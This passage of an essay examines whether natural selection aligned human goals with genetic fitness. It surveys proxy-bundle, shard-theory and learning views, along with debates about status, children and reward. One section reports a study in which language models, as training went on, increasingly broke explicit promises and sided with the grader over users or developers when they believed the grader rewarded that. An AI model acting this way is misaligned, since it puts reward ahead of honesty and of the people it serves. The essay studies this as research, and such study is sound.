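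Alexander was arguing against researchers, including Symons, who wanted to study psychological mechanisms first. Selection changes a mechanism only through its effects on behaviour, and mechanisms are often hard to observe, so Alexander thought researchers had to work out what a behaviour achieves before they could identify the mechanism behind it. He complained that Symons had criticised others for neglecting design without describing a single design mechanism himself. Alexander's argument is a reasonable defence of starting from as-if maximisation, but it gives no reason to stop there, and he agreed that researchers must study function and mechanism together.

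The 1990 version is as flexible as the 2022 one. Alexander allowed for goals that are "even more distantly removed correlates" of reproductive success, so when people pursue something odd, a theorist can propose a longer chain of correlates linking it to reproduction. A theorist could probably do this for the Efe's tobacco.

Alexander argued that the human mind evolved mainly in an environment of other people, and that the environment of human behaviour has therefore changed less since the Pleistocene than researchers often assume. Factories made sugar cheap, but people still live among others who may or may not admire them. If so, the desire for status should have held up better as a proxy for fitness than the taste for sugar has.

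### Has the desire for status held up?

Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, thinks evolution succeeded in making people pursue status. The marks of high status vary enormously between places, from money to military success or technical skill, yet people reliably learn what counts where they live and plan around it. Some pursue decades-long careers, in professions that no ancestor could have imagined, to win prestige by local standards. According to the familiar story about condoms, people kept pursuing the proxy, sex, once technology had separated it from having children. Tyre argues that nothing similar happened to status, which people still recognise and work for.

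After the post drew a lot of criticism, Tyre called it badly written and restated the point more narrowly, arguing that selection can, at least sometimes, make an abstract concept into a long-term goal. Tyre had heard people claim that selection could only instil wants that are close to the senses, such as a taste for sugar. Men's attraction to women does look like that, since a man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive. But Tyre couldn't list the sensory features that would make up status, and people want to be respected even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Tyre did not claim that selection had succeeded in making people pursue fitness, or that aligning AI would be easy.

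Byrnes doubted that status-seeking has to involve a concept of status. Suppose Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table and also dreams of becoming a film star. An observer can call both status-seeking, but Bob need not connect them in his mind. He may just find both futures appealing, perhaps because believing that other people like him is innately motivating. Such a drive would start from face-to-face contact and spread, through learning, to similar situations online. Tyre replied that the many people pursuing prestige in varied forms are some evidence of an implicit concept connected to their planning, though a jumble of narrow adaptations remained possible. Whether the bundle contains a desire for status or a desire to feel liked matters in new conditions. Someone who wants to feel liked might be content with flattering digital companions, while someone who wants status would still care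 what other people think.

Status may also be more than one proxy. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, separate dominance, which people gain through aggression, threats and intimidation, from prestige, which they gain through competence or by benefiting others. *The psychological foundations and socioecological variability of human social status* adds the support of coalitions, and describes how all of these interact with ecological, demographic and cultural conditions. A surgeon may want to be admired but hate being feared. A single weight for "status" can't represent that, and if the weights also vary with the surroundings, a researcher couldn't measure them in one society and apply them in another.

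Tyre raised a more basic worry in a footnote. Perhaps status only seems to have carried over because people use the word "status" for exactly those parts of ancestral status-seeking that still operate today. One commenter pointed out that if human genes had led people to seek something slightly different, people would now call that status. This commenter had learned that being groomed is a mark of status in some primates, but felt no urge to be groomed. Another observed that theory defines inclusive fitness independently of what anybody wants, which makes it easy to see when people miss it. Nobody had defined status well enough to check whether people aim at it precisely.

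This objection weakens the claim that selection succeeded in giving people status as a goal. It weakens Tyre's narrower point much less, because people do make long-term plans around goals that can't be reduced to a list of sights and tastes, whatever those goals should be called.

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight tried to avoid choosing goals to fit behaviour already observed. It is sensible to say that evolution aligned people to avoid starving, because that is a lasting goal with a strong connection to ancestral reproduction. It would be silly to say the same of watching short videos on phones, even though modern people spend a lot of time doing it. So dynomight took a ready-made list from psychology, a 2010 model by Kenrick and colleagues that explicitly relates human goals to reproduction. The seven goals are immediate bodily needs, self-protection,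 affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting.

The blogger dynomight openly made up a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly people pursue each of the seven now compared with the evolutionary past. Status got 10, parenting got 7, and affiliation got only 6, partly because television and the like can substitute for friends. The average was 8.2. Nobody knows how strongly people in the Pleistocene wanted friends. Using someone else's list is still an improvement, because it stops the blogger from adding whatever modern people happen to like. But the scores only cover whether people still want each thing, and the weights are meant to describe how people choose when two of the seven conflict, as in the case of the promotion.

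One of dynomight's explanations for where selection went wrong is that the list of goals is incomplete, so the formula is missing an x. None of the seven goals gives anyone a reason to donate sperm or eggs as widely as possible, as a Dutch man who may have 1,000 biological children did. The competing explanation is that donation is a curiosity and that birth rates are falling mainly because people don't care enough about parenting, which means that its w in the formula is too small.

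### Wanting children is also a proxy

People who think selection did rather well at aligning humans with genetic fitness often cite the wish for children. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observes that many couples who could keep using condoms forever decide to stop, and that some go through IVF, which offers none of the pleasure of sex. These couples seem to be pursuing the propagation of their genes directly, rather than through the proxy of sexual pleasure.

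Scott Alexander had already answered this objection from personal experience, and *Willpower, Human and Machine* repeats the answer. Alexander wants children because of a liking for them and some vague moral obligations around them, but has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. Alexander concludes that wanting children is another proxy, "maybe a little more robust, but not fundamentally different from the sex one". That seems right. Wanting children is closer to fitness than wanting sex is, but a parent who would still love the silicon children that Soares imagined wants something other than the spread of genes. The desire for fit grandchildren that Christiano mentioned is closer still, but can diverge from fitness in the same way.

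The bundle view can include the wish for children in the sum like any other wish, but it must then specify whether that term refers to a child or to the feelings of parenthood. A commenter on dynomight's essay guessed that most people would happily eat a calorie-free sweet that tasted the same as the real one, but would be horrified by raising a fake child. They would also find it deeply wrong to take a pill that gave them the positive emotions of parenthood without a child. If the guess is correct, the term refers to an actual child who does well. The commenter in the 2022 exchange first described people as maximising an inner reward, but someone who did that ought to take the pill.

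## The view that fitness was never a target and values are learned within a lifetime

The first two views measure people's goals against inclusive genetic fitness. People who hold the third view argue that natural selection had no single objective to measure them against, and that people learn their values during their lives from a fairly simple set of innate rewards. These two claims don't depend on each other. Alex Turner, who did much to develop the claim about learning, writes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that evolution "selected for inclusive genetic fitness".

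### Is fitness the target or the measure?

In 2023, Kaj Sotala argued against the idea that selection has a single objective. In Sotala's view, selection acts on particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Sotala imagined a breeder who likes pale moths, whose colour is controlled by one gene with a light version and a dark one. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder finds all of the first group pale enough to breed, along with three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, which gives them fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. But the breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. Whatever the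 breeder had wanted would have ended up with the highest fitness by definition.

The arithmetic stays the same if birds do the selecting instead, by eating the moths they can see. In England, pale moths were better hidden until factories blackened the cities, and dark moths were then better hidden until the air became cleaner. In some bacteria, the favoured traits change in a cycle. When few bacteria make a certain toxin, those that make both the toxin and an antidote kill their competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy. Once none of them make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and after the antidote has disappeared, making the toxin is an advantage again. Sotala concluded that selection favours different traits at different times and has no constant target.

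Selection favoured human traits such as caring about one's offspring and, in some circumstances, sexual jealousy, and people still have both. Sotala therefore thinks that people still mostly act on the drives that selection favoured in them, and that those who put something else ahead of having children are acting on other such drives.

A long reply to Sotala accepted most of these facts but defended the shorthand. The commenter pointed out that cause and effect work differently in the two moth stories. A breeder can choose a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to reproduce. In the wild, pale moths become common when being pale helps them survive and reproduce, and dark moths when being dark does. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what selection favours than a list of colours that keeps changing.

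Another commenter argued that both descriptions fit. Suppose a species moves from a cold place to a warm one. Selection favours long fur and then short fur, but throughout it also favours the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur", which some animals follow. With enough conditions added, such a rule would cover every environment and amount to a complete description of what fitness requires.

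This seems right, and it weakens Sotala's argument. The traits all helped their bearers pass on genes, and "fitness was the objective" is shorthand for that. But animals inherit responses to the conditions their ancestors met, not a general rule to pursue fitness, and this is enough for Sotala to explain why people don't pursue fitness in new conditions.

The first commenter also argued that old drives can produce very new behaviour. The drive to blink is hardly distinct from blinking, but people have to work out how to act on curiosity or altruism. For almost all of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same drives as their ancestors learned to manufacture microscopic things in bulk, set up international organisations, and eradicated smallpox. Sotala replied that people from the distant past would easily have understood why, since they hated disease too and might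 have celebrated the doctors as heroes.

Someone else asked what would show Sotala's account to be wrong. Observing that people have a trait selection favoured, such as two eyes, hardly tests it. The account predicts that people in new surroundings will keep acting on their old drives, but Tooby and Cosmides predict this too. Sotala and supporters of the first view therefore expect much the same behaviour and disagree mainly about whether it counts as a failure.

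### Several objectives fit the same history

Anyone who says that selection had a single objective has to specify it, and Turner doubts that the evidence is enough to do so. Turner's objection to the silicon test in So8res's post made this point. The ancestral record is equally consistent with copying genomes, copying the same information in any material, and any other objective that would have given the same results under those conditions. Only a case in which these objectives would have led to different results could distinguish them, and our ancestors never encountered one.

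Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, and that it is ultimately nonsense to ask whether it "wanted" many descendants or many copies of a genome. This doesn't reassure him, because even if evolution had been shouting at people to stick to their genes, he writes, they wouldn't particularly care.

The ambiguity matters a great deal for the silicon children, but not for a man who never considers donating sperm. Donating would spread both his genome and the information in it, so he does badly by either standard. When someone does badly by every plausible objective, we can say that their goals differ from what selection favoured without knowing exactly what that was.

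### Genes with conflicting interests

Hamilton assigned inclusive fitness to individuals, but an individual's genes don't all benefit from the same outcomes, as Cosmides and Tooby (1981) explained in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*. Most genes are on chromosomes in the cell nucleus, and children get half of these from each parent. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own. Children usually get those only from their mother, so sons usually don't pass them on.

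Suppose a woman can help either her brother or her sister to raise one more child. The extra child has a one-quarter chance of carrying a copy of any given gene in her nucleus, whichever sibling she helps, but it will carry her mitochondrial genes only if it is her sister's. So a mitochondrial gene that made women favour their sisters could spread, even if it made them turn down chances to give a brother much more help. Cosmides and Tooby use the word *coreplicon* for a set of genes whose fitness is maximised by the same outcomes, and a human body contains several.

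Such conflicts occur in some flowering plants, where mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making working pollen. These genes pass to the next generation through seeds but rarely through pollen. Some biologists had argued that the rest of the genome would neutralise any gene that harmed the majority, in a kind of "parliament of the genes". Cosmides and Tooby saw no guarantee of this, because the right mutation may never arise. The majority doesn't always prevail either, since a single gene in fruit flies can turn females into sterile males. No combination of sons and daughters is best for the spread of both nuclear and mitochondrial genes.

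In a later paper, *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) concluded that sexually reproducing individuals can't properly be called inclusive fitness maximisers, because only genes, or sets of genes that replicate together, can have a fitness. According to Gardner and Ubeda (2017), most biologists still think of adaptations as serving the whole organism, though they increasingly recognise that conflict between genes contributes to human disease.

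If Tooby and Cosmides are right, it is, strictly speaking, confused to complain that people fail to maximise their inclusive fitness, but it is less clear that this matters for human goals. They acknowledge that nuclear and mitochondrial genes cooperate in much of what a cell does, and that the nucleus has far more DNA. They expect conflict mainly over reproduction and the treatment of relatives. Such conflict doesn't explain why a woman would choose a promotion over a third child, because her nuclear and mitochondrial genes would both usually do better if she had the child.

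### When organisms act like maximisers

Birch (2015) observes that evolutionary ecologists often assume natural selection maximises fitness. Attempts to prove this have had mixed results. In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, Paternotte (2020) surveys the attempts and separates two easily confused claims. One is that selection maximises something, such as the average fitness of a population. The other is that selection produces individuals who act as if they were maximising something. Either could be true without the other. For instance, when all individuals do what is best for themselves, the whole group may end up worse off.

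Many people took a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 to prove that selection always raises a population's average fitness. On the current interpretation, this holds only if the environment stays the same, and an organism's environment includes the other members of its population, whose genes change as selection proceeds. Sotala gives a textbook example. When a few bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and get more of the water. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, and they produce less fruit than the bushes did because they also have to spend energy on wood.

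Alan Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project is the most ambitious work on the claim about individuals. It connects the equations for changes in gene frequencies with the mathematics of optimisation, and shows that individuals act approximately as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, provided that the effects of others on an individual's fitness simply add up.

The costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule often change as a trait spreads. In an invented example, a bird can help its sibling at a cost of 1. The sibling gains 3 if it isn't helping in return, but only 1 if it is, because the two get in each other's way. With relatedness of 0.5, the benefit weighted by relatedness (rb) is 1.5 when the sibling isn't helping, so helping is worth the cost. When the sibling is helping too, rb is 0.5 and helping isn't worth it. How often the sibling is helping changes as the trait spreads, so there is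 no fixed benefit to weigh against the cost.

Replacing b and c with statistical averages for the population fixes Hamilton's rule, so that it always correctly predicts whether a trait will spread. But the rule is then harder to interpret as describing something an individual is trying to achieve. Paternotte defends the general version anyway, arguing that it is difficult to say in advance what an agent can or can't care about.

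In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) started from the genes and asked what goal the resulting individuals would seem to have. In their model, individuals live in local patches and interact with their neighbours, and selection continues until no new type can invade. They found no simple goal that works in general, because a gene's success depends on what happens over many generations, not just on how its current bearer does. But when selection is weak, individuals act as if maximising a weighted sum of their own material payoffs and those of others. This goal combines self-interest, concern for how the group would do if everyone acted the same way, and rivalry with neighbours.

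Biologists often describe organisms as though they had goals, saying for example that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals that would eat it. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha says this is legitimate if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits all evolved because they contributed to its fitness. He finds no theoretical justification for the claim that selection maximises fitness in general, so biologists who assume that organisms are well adapted have to defend this with evidence. In a review of the book, Robert Wilson objects that, taken strictly, the condition would disqualify almost every organism, since most contain some genes that work against the rest. He thinks unity of purpose is a matter of degree in both plants and people.

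These results concern only how organisms behave, and would apply equally to creatures with no minds. They support the third view only to the extent that they make it less surprising that people don't act like fitness maximisers. Selection produces organisms that act this way only under special conditions, which didn't always hold for our ancestors. But the results don't show that fitness is an empty idea, since the same mathematics determines which way selection is pushing a gene.

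### Has humanity succeeded by evolution's standard?

Some people accept that evolution had a standard and argue that humans have met it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell takes the standard to be something like the number of copies of human genes. Humans score more than 10,000 on a scale where an ordinary great ape species scores 1. If intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, Cannell would expect ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that stopped having young, but there are none.

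A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that increase their total number of copies. TekhneMakre described a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than everyone else but makes the whole species reproduce slightly less for each copy in existence. With invented numbers, suppose that parents start out with two offspring each on average, that carriers always have 5% more than non-carriers, and that the gene cuts everyone's reproduction by 20% once the whole population has it. The first carrier has 2.1 offspring. Because carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, the gene spreads to the entire population, which then averages 1.68. A gene with the opposite effects would have increased the population, but selection would have eliminated it.

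Cannell answered that such a gene may fail in the long run, because groups that carry it will shrink or die out and others will replace them. That can happen, but TekhneMakre thought competition between genes within a species shapes organisms far more than competition between species does.

The size of a population is weak evidence of its members' goals. Another commenter proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans by this measure. But cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, not because cows have become unusually devoted to spreading their genes. Humans are numerous largely because of farming, medicine and other technology, which people developed for their own reasons.

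The two continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023. Cannell thought it irrelevant that many people have few children, since in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce at all. TekhneMakre thought it mattered whether people could have had more children if they had tried, and many obviously could have. TekhneMakre added that many people would be revolted by a world populated entirely by copies of themselves, which a fitness maximiser ought to want.

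By the end, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made much sense to say that evolution has a utility function or that humans are misaligned with it, because evolution doesn't plan ahead. This is close to Sotala's view, not Cannell's. But TekhneMakre had already explained that the original comparison doesn't require a utility function, only a process that selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that try to do another.

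Katja Grace proposed a broader standard, in which natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, memorable ideas, useful tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. Humans may not have as many children as they could, but they have a reasonable chance of spreading through the galaxy and lasting a very long time. If so, they would be doing astonishingly well by this standard.

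One reply was that this amounts to group selection. Selection will favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction, as long as their own share of the group keeps growing. Another reply was that staying alive and acquiring resources help with nearly any goal. A species that cared only about music would also have reason to settle other planets, so settling them would be little evidence that humans share the standard that selection applied. Grace's standard is also so broad that people might meet it while caring about almost anything.

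### How a bite of pizza becomes a want

To explain where people's goals come from if selection didn't supply them directly, Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain. This triggers credit assignment, in which the brain picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that seeing friends would be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, the habit of taking out a wallet after ordering, and the decision to lift the slice while hungry.

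The next time this person leaves work with friends, some of those thoughts come more readily, and going for pizza seems like a good idea before there is any pizza to taste. Going for pizza is now a learned value. Only the response to certain tastes was innate, since the genome could not have specified pizza shops or these particular friends.

Turner's thesis is based on the fact that none of the thoughts in the example was about reward. Reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever led up to it, but it doesn't automatically become what the agent wants. If someone had instead sat down thinking "eating this will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and after enough meals this person might care about reward for its own sake.

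All successful thoughts have reward in common, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean everyone should end up wanting reward itself. He asks why a robot that earns reward for putting away trash in a blue room doesn't learn to care about the blue walls, which were also there every time. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, so selection alone can't favour agents that want reward over agents that want tidy rooms.

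The comparison with blue walls is weaker for someone with a varied life. Most people eat, work and fall in love in rooms of many colours, but reinforcing any of these activities always involves some kind of reward. Turner concedes that a broad range of tasks might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens its own habits only in its own setting. But he points out that reinforcement also strengthens the activities themselves.

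Some theorems also show that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume that the learner tries everything. A person who did this and found cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it. Real people don't explore like this. Many have never tried cocaine, so its reward has never reinforced anything, and they can foresee that addiction would harm the things they already care about. Turner thinks this foresight is also why people would usually refuse to stimulate their own reward circuits directly. Someone who has learned to care about dogs can predict that doing so would make them stop looking after dogs.

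Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into *shard theory* in 2022. A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that formed around similar rewards and become active in similar situations. The person in the example might have one shard that steers them towards pizza and another that steers them towards seeing friends. The smell of a pizzeria activates the first, and a text message from a friend activates the second. When both are active, each makes the person more likely to choose some plans and less likely to choose others.

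A shard's influence depends on what has activated it, unlike the fixed weights in the proxy bundle. A shard can also form around anything a person has learned to recognise, such as chess or a football club, and not only around ancestral proxies for fitness. This lets shard theory readily explain why people want such varied things. It also makes the theory hard to test, because almost any want could have some history of reward behind it.

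The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection, that many human values are partly heritable, which is surprising if everyone learns their values from a few simple rewards. But heritable values can still be learned. Someone who inherits a strong response to company may learn to value parties and large families, while someone with a similar upbringing but a weaker response may learn to value solitude. The more these inherited differences affect people's values, though, the less simple the innate part can be.

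### Byrnes on innate drives and learning

Steve Byrnes agrees with much of this picture but thinks that learning pulls people's desires closer to reward than Turner suggests. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on brain-like AI, Byrnes describes an innate reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and there are various social drives. Two learning algorithms run throughout a person's life. One learns how the world works and finds plans. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, this algorithm updates your beliefs but not your desires. The other updates your desires, so if you try a new activity and find it very pleasant, you will want to do it again. It can also remove desires, as when people with depression stop enjoying things and lose the urge to do them.

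With enough experience, a person's desires should match the reward function more and more closely, including any loopholes in it. People still care about things that bring them little reward, partly because they can avoid experiences that would change what they want. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked, to avoid getting addicted. Somebody devoted to preventing nuclear war would likewise refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is.

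Byrnes thinks compassion needs a further explanation. In a thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers you a button that will put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien and save 100,000 people from contracting HIV. You press it, knowing that nobody will ever find out. Each day the being returns with a worse offer, until on the tenth day the button will destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get your spouse a small bubble tea. A simple learner that had faced no bad consequences for pressing the button might keep pressing it, but most people would be horrified by the last offer.

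According to Byrnes, this is because the human reward function responds to thoughts as well as events. Thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in the same way that stubbing a toe is. The brain has crude, innate detectors for human faces, voices and touch. When these detect a person, another part of the brain learns what people are like, including when they suffer. When nobody is there, that part stops learning but still responds, so it can react to the thought of someone far away, or even of aliens without faces. Because it isn't learning at those times, people don't gradually learn that distant suffering has no consequences for them.

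Byrnes calls this a simplified sketch, and the thought experiment can't confirm the mechanism, since other theories of compassion also predict that people would refuse. In Turner's account, learned values last largely because people protect them, but Byrnes's sketch describes how the brain may also protect some of them without the person having to do anything.

### Do capable planners come to pursue reward?

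In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay applied to model-free learning, in which an agent adjusts its tendencies to act without predicting the results of its actions. This restriction matters for humans because people do make predictions, especially before important decisions. An agent that can foresee which plan will bring the most reward can choose that plan, even if it has never tried it.

Gwern thinks that Turner's thesis fails even with the restriction, because a simple learning rule can produce an agent that learns in a more sophisticated way. If a gambling machine has two arms and only the left one pays, a basic neural network learns to pull the left arm. If the payout then moves to the right arm, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly undoes the habit. The same learning rule can also train a network that has a memory and receives a record of its past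 rewards, with the payout moving many times during training. After this training, when the payout moves, the network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then abruptly switches, without any more training. This second network appears to be pursuing the reward.

This is a good argument that reward can become an agent's goal, which Turner explicitly allows, but it doesn't show that reward usually does. On a gambling machine, there is nothing to want except the payout. Someone who wanted pizza, rather than the reward from eating it, would also go elsewhere if their usual shop closed, so switching shops wouldn't prove that they were after the reward. A test would have to separate the reward from the thing that normally brings it.

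Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). During training, such a model's reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores its answers. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

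The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At an early stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. By a late stage, the rate had risen to 87% for the first copy and fallen to 9% for the second. Across 14 coding tests, models also sided more often with the grader over users or developers as training went on. Their choices between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

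Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can earn a lot of reward without having any concept of it. But their results show that reinforcement learning can make an agent care more about what gets rewarded, and that the effect can grow with training. This fits Byrnes's river better than Turner's expectation that reward would remain a secondary concern. It is uncertain how far this applies to people, because these models had learned about graders from text before the reinforcement began, whereas infants start getting rewards long before they have a concept of reward.

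The evidence among adults is mixed. Turner guesses in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself. Yet people usually say that they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would simulate a life of wonderful experiences. A neuroscientist who has studied dopamine argued that people do pursue reward but are bad at it, and that when they imagine the machine, the vivid, unpleasant thought of abandoning their families outweighs all the pleasures they would have inside.

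Turner could accept that description and draw the opposite conclusion, because a person whose choices depend on how they feel now about leaving their family is acting on a learned value. The disagreement is about whether refusing to enter the machine is a mistake. If it is, people who reason more carefully should be more willing to enter. The neuroscientist expects this but isn't sure how anyone would test whether people are ultimately pursuing reward.

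## Why selection would build in proxies rather than fitness itself

All three views accept that people's innate drives respond to things like sweetness, pain and company, not to fitness. This is surprising, because someone who wanted only to spread their genes, and treated food and friends as means to that end, ought to leave many descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people care about anything other than successful descendants if those are the measure of evolutionary success. Some answers are that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, got feedback about it too late to learn from, and couldn't foresee what other people would do. Another is that proxies worked well enough while conditions stayed the same.

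### A concept that nobody had

Quintin Pope argued in the comments on So8res's post that nobody can come to value inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) without having the idea of it. Genes affect how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but values form during a person's life, and nobody had the idea of IGF until Hamilton worked it out in the 1960s. No reward system could have led a Pleistocene forager to value IGF, so selection could not favour reward systems that did. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if circuitry that selection had shaped around other ideas happened to make people value IGF as soon as they could learn about it. It would be like landing a plane at a particular airport by adjusting the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport was.

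James Payor disagreed that ancestral humans had no idea resembling IGF. According to Payor, they had some sense of how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was, and Payor's own values include some of this. Pope replied that these ideas are related to IGF but not the same, and that the difference matters for things like donating sperm as often as possible. Pope added that people are more likely to value the ideas their ancestors had than IGF itself.

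Pope's argument explains well why nobody is born caring about Hamilton's sum, but not why people lack a strong drive towards something close to it. Selection can make people want things they have to learn to recognise. Babies don't know what men and women are, but they find out, and most later become attracted to one or the other. If selection could do that with sex, it might have done it with any idea that people had for long enough.

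### Grandchildren as a better proxy

Our ancestors could count their surviving grandchildren. That number is a much better guide to fitness than sweetness or status because it reflects how many children a person had, how many of them lived, and whether the survivors found partners.

In an online debate about Pope's argument, one participant imagined a person whose only motive was to have as many grandchildren as possible. The participant claimed that such a person would have higher fitness than someone with the usual motives, certainly today and probably in ancestral conditions too. Yet the participant felt only slightly better picturing a couple of grandchildren than none, and felt worse picturing 100. A liking for books influenced the participant's daily life far more. If the lack of a concept were the only obstacle, selection should have made grandchildren the main thing people want.

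The other side replied that selection did instil this desire to some degree. Christiano would presumably agree, since he thinks people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren. One person's feelings about grandchildren are also weak evidence of how other people feel. But the argument requires only that the desire for grandchildren doesn't usually override people's other motives, and few people would claim that it does.

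The participant suggested several other obstacles. Working out how a friendship made today will affect the number of one's grandchildren takes time and effort, and early humans may not have been able to plan that far ahead. Selection also has to start from the drives animals already have, and animals wanted food and sex long before any of them could think about grandchildren. There may also be no gene whose variants make people care more about a particular learned idea. Turner argued similarly in reply to Soares that evolution can't directly optimise high-level features of thought, such as a readiness to cheat when one knows a certain opportunity exists.

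These are guesses, and nobody has tested them against one another. Even if selection could install the grandchild counter, a person who had it would want more grandchildren but still not know how to get them.

### How many lives it takes to learn

Suppose a woman wants as many surviving children as possible and has to decide whether to live on the coast or inland. People on the coast have 0.1 more surviving children on average, but the number varies a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The usual formula for the number of people she would have to observe in each place is

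n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.1² ≈ 3,500

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real one. She therefore needs to know the outcomes of about 7,000 lives lived under similar conditions, but she will live only one and won't know its outcome until she is too old to use the information.

Selection can act on differences in reproduction that are too small for a person to detect. If people average two surviving children, an extra 0.1 is a 5% advantage. In a simple model where children copy their parents, an inherited liking for the coast with that advantage would spread from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations, even if no one knew why they liked the coast.

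Feedback about proxies comes much sooner. Suppose the woman likes eating fish and is comparing two fishing spots whose average daily catches differ by one standard deviation of the day-to-day variation. By the same formula, she needs only 16 days at each spot.

Pope also argued that IGF would be hard to instil in any learner, because differences in IGF take so long to appear that a reward for increasing it would rarely influence anyone's thinking. The connection between an act and its result can also be weak. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and the chance varies with the partners' age and health. Mutations can easily make people want sex more or less, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is vastly harder for mutations to produce a person who knows those probabilities.

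The economist Arthur Robson modelled this problem in 2001. As Samuelson and Swinkels summarise it, people have to learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. If they valued only descendants, they would have too small a sample to learn from, but they can learn faster if they also value certain nutrients. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add that on Robson's account, utility functions let people respond flexibly to new circumstances, because selection sets what they find desirable and they work out how to get it. But people who value a nutrient will still learn very quickly how to get more of it even if it stops being useful.

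The argument from feedback applies to people who learn by trial and error. Someone who understands how the world works can pursue a goal without ever seeing the result, as people do when they try to protect generations that will live long after them. But people needed thousands of years of accumulated culture before they could form such goals. Early humans relied much more on experience, which gave them very little information about fitness.

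### Simulated agents that did better without fitness as their reward

The grid-world agents of Singh, Lewis and Barto ate more when their reward function also penalised thirst. In a longer paper published in 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function for a given agent as

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a lifetime spent learning from reward function r in an environment drawn at random, and F(h) is the fitness that results. In words, r* is whichever reward function leads to the most fitness on average. The candidates include one that rewards fitness and nothing else, so the best function can't do worse than that one, by definition. The experiments are useful because they show how large the gap can be, and why.

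In one of them, a simulated bird hunts for worms in a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

| Reward function | Average worms eaten |
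|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness) | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a large bonus for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about fitness did far worse than one that wandered at random. It planned carefully, but its model of the world made predictions from its current observations alone. It therefore expected food where it had eaten before, and got stuck. The best reward function gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating, which kept the bird moving between corridors even though its beliefs about where to find worms were still wrong.

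Animals seem to have a built-in taste for novelty. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and exploring stays rewarding even when it is no longer paired with food. This is evidence against psychologists' earlier view that animals might learn to explore because exploring had led to food.

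Singh and colleagues concede that an agent rewarded for fitness alone could maximise it, given a long enough life, a stable world and a good enough learning method. Proxies therefore compensate for short lives, changing environments and limited learning, and a more capable agent might need fewer proxies. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes later attempts to replace Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search with a search over programs that generate rewards.

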